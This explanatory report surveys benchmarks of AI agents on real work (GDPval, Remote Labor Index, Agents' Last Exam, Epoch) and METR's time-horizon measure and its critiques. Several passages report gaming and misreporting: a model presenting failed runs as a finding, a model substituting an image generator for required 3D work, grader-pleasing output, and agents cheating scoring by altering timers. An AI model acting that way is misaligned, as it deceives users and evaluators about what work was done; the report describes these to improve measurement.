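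*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides the digital occupations in O*NET into 55 fields. More than 250 experts helped collect its 1,490 tasks, mostly from projects that had taken days or weeks. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Sun said the team created the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The researchers accepted only tasks with a checkable result. They would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original's.

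Epoch's sample is the smallest. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In an earlier attempt, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that Epoch staff had done, and the agents failed all three.

### What the machine has to work with

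In GDPval, the model gets the full context of the task in its instructions, with up to 17 reference files in the published subset. Real work seldom starts this way. An accountant, for example, may spend a morning finding out which figures a client needs before she can begin. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, the models' work got worse.

The freelancers who supplied the Remote Labor Index projects also supplied the briefs and input files, so a capable person can do each job with what the machine receives. In Agents' Last Exam, the machine gets a description of the task, the input files and a virtual computer with the right software installed. It often has to switch between clicking through a program's menus and typing commands.

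The models Epoch tested had to find more of the context themselves, as a new employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes two typical failures. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as an important finding about those models. Nobody had told it to check for this mistake, but a competent researcher would have checked anyway.

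### Who judges the result

GDPval's judges are professionals from the occupation being tested. They see the request and two or more pieces of work, without being told which came from a person, and rank them. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the machine's work wins or ties. OpenAI tried to keep the comparisons blind, but some models had recognizable styles, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

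If 10% of comparisons between equally good professionals ended in a tie, each would win 45% and so win or tie 55%. A machine therefore needs to score somewhat more than 50% on this measure to match the professionals. The average also doesn't show how reliable the machine is. A score of 50% could mean that it always matches the expert on half of the tasks, or that it matches the expert half of the time on every task.

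In the Remote Labor Index, trained evaluators compare the machine's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's evaluators. This comparison favors the Remote Labor Index because evaluators who reject nearly everything will usually agree. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

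The Center for AI Safety tried to replace these evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate on earlier models matched the human one. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made the picture with an image generator instead. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file, and current models are still poor at using 3D software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing them.

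Newer models may also be getting better at scoring well with automatic graders. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one user's impression, but it fits the pattern the Center for AI Safety measured.

Agents' Last Exam avoids the problem by having a program compare the result with an expert's reference files or a list of measurable requirements. Epoch scores a model by the percentage of items it meets on a rubric, which lists what Epoch would expect from an employee doing the task. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

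### The results so far

| Test | What the score counts | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, the successor (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
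| Agents' Last Exam, full passes | Tasks that meet every requirement | Under 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest (GPT-5.5, June 2026) | About 24% overall (GPT-5.5, July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam, partial credit | Average share of the marks | – | GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Rubric items met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | No model met the employee standard (November 2026) |

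GDPval's 47.6% is for models from 2025, and newer ones very probably do better. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's models had been rising at a roughly steady rate. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the gain in the table. Scores on the two versions are not comparable because the second has different, longer tasks.

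The Remote Labor Index score has risen fastest, from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in 13 months. The first large jump came in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the newer model of that name. In the same comparison, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, an analyst's commentary (Hinchcliffe, 2026), lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, so Claude Fable 5.2 alone accounts for about half of the rise.

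Part of the earlier increase came from better equipment. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, which is a lot given that half of the projects had cost $200 or less when a person did them.

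*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates on Agents' Last Exam of 23.8% for GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, and 22.8% for Fable 5 on the tasks it answered itself. In June, the systems that Sun and colleagues tested had an average pass rate below 1% on the hardest tier. The November results use partial credit, so they don't show whether agents now complete more tasks.

Epoch's test has been running for only a few weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the newest models still fell short of the standard for employees.

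### How a machine can be 90% right and finish almost nothing

Suppose a machine attempts 100 projects, each with 40 requirements. It meets 90% of the 4,000 requirements and misses 400. The number of projects it completes depends on how the misses are spread across the projects.

| Where the 400 misses fall | Average score | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Four in every project | 90% | 0 |
| At random | 90% | 1 or 2 |
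| All in the same 10 projects | 90% | 90 |

If a machine meets 90% of the requirements on projects that have 40 requirements each, and its misses fall at random, it will meet every requirement on only about 1.5% of the projects (0.9⁴⁰). A client who needs every requirement met would reject nearly all of its work, despite its high partial-credit score. If the machine improved to meeting 98% of requirements, with the misses still at random, it would complete about 45% of the projects (0.98⁴⁰). Its partial-credit score would rise by 8 points, while the share of projects it completed would rise by more than 40.

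Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so Epoch's 65% does not mean that models can do 65% of the tasks. More than 35% of the effort may also remain, since the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they came up with promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

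Researchers increasingly publish both kinds of score. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for work, lists several tests with both, including Agents' Last Exam and a new version of OSWorld, the test of computer use. Having both makes it easier to see whether a low completion rate comes from near misses or from attempts that fell far short.

A model can be useful long before its work is reliable enough to go unchecked, if checking the work takes much less time than doing it. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes her seven hours and a review takes one. If the model succeeds 47.6% of the time, she spends an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7 hours, or about 4.7. If it succeeds only 2.5% of the time, she spends about 7.8 hours, which is longer than working alone.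 The model saves her time on average only if it succeeds more than once in seven attempts.

### Why the scores differ so much

A single model's scores also vary greatly from test to test, so differences between models do not explain the spread. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands. It passed about 24% of Agents' Last Exam and completed 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index.

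Models score lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, whose tasks are shorter and more self-contained, but the difference in length does not seem to explain the lower scores. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken a person, the models did no worse on the longer ones. Models can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

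The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models are good at producing. The Remote Labor Index has more 3D design, video and audio. Such work often requires unfamiliar software, and one visible or audible flaw is enough to spoil it. The parts of a whole project must also fit together. For example, an architect's client needs the floor plan, the furniture layout and the pictures of the finished room to match.

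Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. OpenAI writes out the full context for a GDPval task, so the person who prepares the instructions has already used some judgement in deciding what the problem is, which files matter and what form the answer should take. Making these decisions is a large part of the work in many jobs.

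The tests' different standards for success widen the gap further. A model that makes a few mistakes in each piece of work can score 65% on Epoch's rubric, but on the Remote Labor Index any one of those mistakes might lead a client to reject the project. GPT-6 Astra's two scores could therefore both accurately reflect the same level of skill.

### From test scores to the size of the overlap

Each test leaves out most work, so none of these percentages is the share of all human work that machines can do. Suppose half of all working hours are spent on digital work, half of those hours go to self-contained tasks, and a machine succeeds at 40% of a fair sample of those tasks. If the tasks are equally long, the test shows that the machine can do 10% of all work and fails at 15%. The other 75% is untested, and the machine may well be able to do some of it.

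GDPval comes closest to covering the economy, because Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations by their total earnings. But it includes only 44 of the 831 occupations for which they calculated wages, with 30 tasks each. It also leaves out physical work, private data, companies' own software and communication with other people. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A strong GDPval score is good evidence that machines can write a nurse manager's reports, but it is no evidence that they can run a ward.

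The Remote Labor Index gives the best evidence of whether machines can finish a job without help, and its 41.3% success rate was measured on paid work rather than artificial exercises. However, companies tend to hire freelancers for work that an outsider can do from a written brief. The sample therefore contains little work that depends on knowing the company and its people, which is probably harder for machines.

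Agents' Last Exam covers more fields, but only tasks that a program can mark. If machines improve fastest on such tasks, the exam may overstate the overlap in law or design because it leaves out tasks that require judgement. Epoch's sample has the opposite bias. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks helps Epoch find out what models still cannot do, but if it keeps removing them, the score will understate how much of its staff's work machines have taken over.

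Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think representative samples are a mistake. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET. Their own test covers fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the greatest effect, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That is reasonable for comparing expensive new models, but such a sample can't show how much of all human work machines can do. The worker evaluations by Mertens and colleagues use a much larger sample of O*NET tasks, though only text-based ones.

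Developers also have an interest in the results. OpenAI designed GDPval and ran the first tests, though it published a table in which a competitor's model came first. GDPval's successor, GDPval v2, is internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. OpenAI also announced GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK reports that Astra's score covered 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. If Fable averaged 60% on its 113 tasks, full marks on the missing nine would raise its score to 63% and zeros would lower it to 56%, so the missing tasks alone could change the gap considerably but not close it.

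Agents' Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index keep most of their tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. Developers can still choose how much computing time to give a model and which results to announce. Independent testers can underestimate a model if they give it poor tools or too small a budget. Both problems are easier to spot when testers publish the settings and costs alongside the score.

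## Measuring growth by the length of tasks machines complete

Each test of paid work reports the percentage of its own tasks that machines complete, so scores on different tests aren't directly comparable. A test also stops showing progress once machines pass nearly all of it. Time horizons instead express the result in hours of skilled human work. Because the unit stays the same, researchers can follow progress from models that could do a few seconds of work to models that can do days of it.

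Researchers at METR introduced the measure in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it in five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. They used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out the program file from a list of four file names, which takes about three seconds. Another is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours.
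2. Time skilled people doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
3. Have a model attempt each task about eight times, and count each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

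### Calculating a horizon

The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with human working time in place of a benchmark's estimated difficulty:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and β that best match the results. Similar tasks get less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks instead of 16.

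Suppose the best fit for an invented model, with t in minutes, is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 3.83 − 0.8 ln t

At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so ln t is 3.83/0.8, or 4.79, and t is 120 minutes. At 80%, the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so ln t is 3.05 and t is 21 minutes. The same curve predicts success rates of about 25% on an eight-hour task and about 8% on a 40-hour task.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Separate problems don't add up to a longer task, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics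 problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. Part of the improvement came from models recovering better from mistakes. In 12 of 31 sampled failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32 failures, although it gave up too early in half of the 32.

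The table shows METR's later estimates, which use a revised set of tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Predates the March 2026 correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | Yes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | Yes |
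| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours or more | Beyond the reliable range | No |

The first five estimates come from January 2026, when METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Some horizons changed considerably from the earlier estimates, even though the models hadn't changed. For example, GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the original GPT-4's fell by 35%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the revised tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to a change in testing software.

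On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made all the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had exaggerated their horizons. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. At most, it would reduce Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 5.3 hours to about 4.3.

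By then, models could do most of the tasks in the set. METR needs some tasks that a model fails to tell where its success rate drops, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) describes the excitement the result still caused online, including talk of AI "taking off".

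### The November 2026 update

METR needed harder tasks to measure newer models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next set of results, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

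Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. He says the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

The new figure is close to a projection from the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months later. Doubling every 3.6 months would raise 12 hours to about 46 in that time, which is close to a 40-hour week. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the tasks have changed and Opus 4.6's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

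### How reliable are the longest horizons?

Paying several people to spend a week on the same task is expensive, and many of them would fail, so METR estimates the length of most long tasks. In the January set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A researcher, sometimes with an expert's help, estimated how long the rest would take.

METR checked the accuracy of such judgements on tasks for which it had both an estimate and measured times. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of METR's best figure for the task's true length. A task that METR lists as taking 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

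These errors probably make the longest listed times too high on average, since some tasks are at the top of the list because someone guessed too high. METR calculated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

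A few tasks can also change the measured horizon a lot. When METR left out the tasks that it had made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. The difference came mostly from a few machine-learning problems of a kind the model was generally good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, whose answers the model might otherwise have learned.

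The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR calculated that if Claude Opus 4.6 had made no mistakes on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though the model would have done better. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

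These problems make any single horizon uncertain, but they affect the growth rate less. Because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the horizon of every model that attempts it, Kwa and colleagues are more confident about how fast horizons grow than about how long any one horizon is. This reasoning is weaker for the latest models, whose horizons depend most on the few longest tasks.

### Tasks that require judgement

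A program can score every task in the original set. In November, METR also tested models on judgement tasks relevant to AI research that have no quick check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

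One would expect this if training works best where a program can check the answers. It also seriously limits the idea that a model with a work-week horizon can do a week of a researcher's work, because a researcher who can carry out any experiment but never thinks of a useful one still needs somebody else to choose which to run.

However, the results don't show how far the models fell short. A count of useful designs stays at zero while the designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough. The count also depends on how demanding the judges are. If METR's staff would reject nine out of ten designs by their own colleagues, a model would have to fail far more than ten times, perhaps 100, before the failures were strong evidence that its designs were worse than theirs. Philosophical arguments are hard to score for a different reason, which is that competent philosophers disagree about which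 arguments are good, so the testers must decide whose scores count as correct.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. He thinks researchers need to do much more of this testing.

### Whose working time?

A time horizon compares a model with the particular people METR timed. They were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the sample exceedingly small and biased, and says METR drew it from its own peers.

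Averaging the times of only the successful attempts introduces another bias. People made 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original set and succeeded in 286. If slower people were more likely to give up, that average is shorter than the time a typical professional would need.

On the other hand, METR's participants knew little about the projects before they started, which made them slower than people who did the same work every day. Kwa and colleagues tested this on repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours.

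This would make the estimated doubling time wrong if the error were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is quite possible, since knowing a project well probably saves more time on a week's work than on a five-minute repair. If METR had instead overstated the length of every task by a factor of three, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same.

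### Is half the time often enough?

Many jobs need a success rate above 50%, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. For the models in the original study, they were a sixth to a quarter as long as those at 50%, though they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207.

The difference can be much larger for a particular model. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Readers who saw only the 50% figure would have overestimated how much more reliable the new model was.

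A horizon at 99% success would be closer to what many jobs require, but METR says measuring it would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short. For the invented model above, the 99% horizon is about 23 seconds. One broken task among 50 would also lower a perfect model's measured success rate to 98%. METR has not measured horizons at higher success rates, but it expects them to follow a similar trend because those at 50% and 80% do.

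### Clean tests and messy work

Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are too artificial for us to learn much from them about real work. He relies largely on differences that METR itself had listed. A program has to score the result, which leaves less room for open-ended work. The machine never has to cooperate or compete with anyone and seldom has to use a limited resource carefully, and a mistake rarely has serious consequences.

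To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real open-source software projects. Horizons there doubled even faster, about every 70 days, although this may be partly because the estimated times for the easier problems were too short.

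This is a good reply to the claim that the growth exists only on artificial tasks, but a weaker one to Witkin's general objection, because even the messier tasks had automatic scoring. The work-week figure may therefore be a poor guide to how long a task a model could handle in an ordinary job.

OpenAI has published some evidence from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks for the company's own researchers.

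| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October. This implies a doubling time of about five months, though the calculation is very rough, with only two points for each curve. Both horizons are far shorter than a work week.

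In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He adds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. He blames benchmarks for favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can mark.

Part of the gap may come from the people used for comparison. If the difference METR found in its own software applies, a task that takes an outside contractor 40 hours might take someone who knows the project about 2 to 8 hours. So if OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, a horizon of about two hours on its scale could be consistent with a work week on METR's. METR's finding comes from a small number of repairs, so it can't establish how much of the gap this explains. Still,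 comparing the two figures requires knowing whose working time each is based on.

### When a model cheats

Automatic scoring also lets a model pass without doing the job. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might alter the timer instead. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. In January, METR changed or removed tasks that had been easy to cheat on.

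When evaluators catch a model cheating on a task, they can count the run as a failure or leave it out. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have succeeded honestly. Leaving the run out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but the remaining runs may not be typical.

The choice can matter a great deal. Imagine 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cheats. If the curve has the same slope as in the earlier example, the 50% horizon would be as follows:

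| Treatment of the 30 cheats | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 4.8 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 11.5 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 23 hours |

Anyone comparing models would need to treat them all the same way, and a model that frequently cheats needs more than one published value.

### Alternatives to human time

All of these horizons are based on the assumption that the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He estimated each task's difficulty from how the systems performed and compared it with the time people had taken. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with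 each doubling of the time people took.

Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours would be, although both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the easier progress between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Fithian's own estimates, which allow for the uneven relationship between human time and difficulty, better predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation. He recommends publishing them with charts that show whether human time still tracks difficulty, especially as researchers add longer tasks.

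Testers could also record other features of each task, as Kwa and colleagues did with messiness. Two tasks may each take a person eight hours, but one has clear instructions and instant feedback while the other requires finding out what the client wants. Charting separate horizons for the two kinds would show whether machines were catching up on both. This would require far more tasks, since splitting them leaves fewer in each group.

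Human time may become a less meaningful measure for very long projects. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff guessed that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, but doubted whether the concept of a horizon would still work for several weeks of labour. A team can usually divide a month-long project into parts, which is hard to do with an hour of debugging. A model might then complete the project by doing many shorter tasks, even if it couldn't do anything that requires a month of continuous thought.

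METR has also proposed measuring money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person above it. The measure includes the cost of labour, running the model and computing for experiments. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, it also gives credit for partial progress.

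METR tried the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each 1% improvement in speed took people about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while apparent gains from two older models were noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, but METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

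## Whether tasks become automatable suddenly or gradually

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually half the time. It is one point on the curve of success rate against task length, and the slope of that curve determines what happens to other tasks as the horizon grows. If success falls steeply with length, a small improvement lets the model succeed at a narrow band of tasks it used to fail, and changes little elsewhere. If success falls slowly, the same improvement makes the model slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues call the first pattern "crashing waves" and the second "rising tides".

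The slope is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are 0 at a 50% success rate, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. The table shows three invented models that all have a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Change in log-odds when tasks are ten times longer | 12-minute task | 2-hour task | 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
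| −1.35 | 79% | 50% | 21% |
| −0.27 | 57% | 50% | 43% |

If developers extend all three models' horizons to 20 hours, each model's success rate on 20-hour tasks rises to 50%. That is a gain of 45 percentage points for the model with the steepest curve but only 7 for the one with the flattest. Someone whose job consists of 20-hour tasks would find the first change startling and might not notice the second.

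### A fixed chance of failure per minute

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason why success falls with length. Suppose a task is a chain of steps that a model must all get right, and that its chance of failing is the same for every minute of work the task would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

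where h is its 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, so Ord calls h the model's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A model with a half-life of two hours completes 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. This explains why a model that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by starting again on Tuesday. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

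The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was a quarter as long, which is within the margin of error. A factor of 70 is about six doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, a model that succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of a given length should arrive about three and a half years after one that succeeds half the time.

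Near the 50% horizon, Ord's curve has a slope of about −3.2, so it predicts crashing waves. But it fits human performance poorly. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the curve predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was over 20%.

Hamilton (2026) let the failure rate change during a task by modelling the chance of completing a task of length t as p = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. He estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the rate probably isn't constant. With κ at 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 20% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 6% under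 a constant rate. But it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about six seconds, compared with nearly two minutes under a constant rate.

A success curve that falls more slowly than Ord's can result from averaging over tasks of different difficulty, so it doesn't show that models become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The failure rate is constant within every task, and the average success rate is 50% at about an hour and a half. At eight hours, the average is still 25%, because models succeed at half of the easier tasks. A single half-life of an hour and a half would predict a tenth of that. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

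Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to compare how often two attempts at the same task both succeed with how often a single attempt succeeds. The comparison gave no evidence that the failure rate falls. For five leading models in METR's first data release, it suggested that either the failure rate rises or difficulty for the model grows faster than the time people need. In the newer release, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The analysis also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which the data can't confirm.

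These disputes matter most for jobs that require high reliability. METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the existing results about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long.

### A study of 6,648 work tasks

The main evidence for rising tides comes from Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. The July 2026 version of their study covers 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers worked as follows:

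1. They asked GPT-4 which O*NET tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10%. It picked 11,768 of 18,786.
2. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each with all the necessary information in about 150 words.
3. Five models answered each example in at most 700 words.
4. A US worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person and rated the five answers from 1 to 9. The researchers did not say that AI had written them.

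Workers gave an answer a 7 if a manager would accept it without edits, an 8 if it matched an average worker's quality and a 9 if it was better than that. So far, the researchers have 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples, drawn from 6,648 tasks. Half the examples would take a person 2.75 hours or more. Workers rated 60% of the answers at least 7, about 50% at least 8 and 27% at 9.

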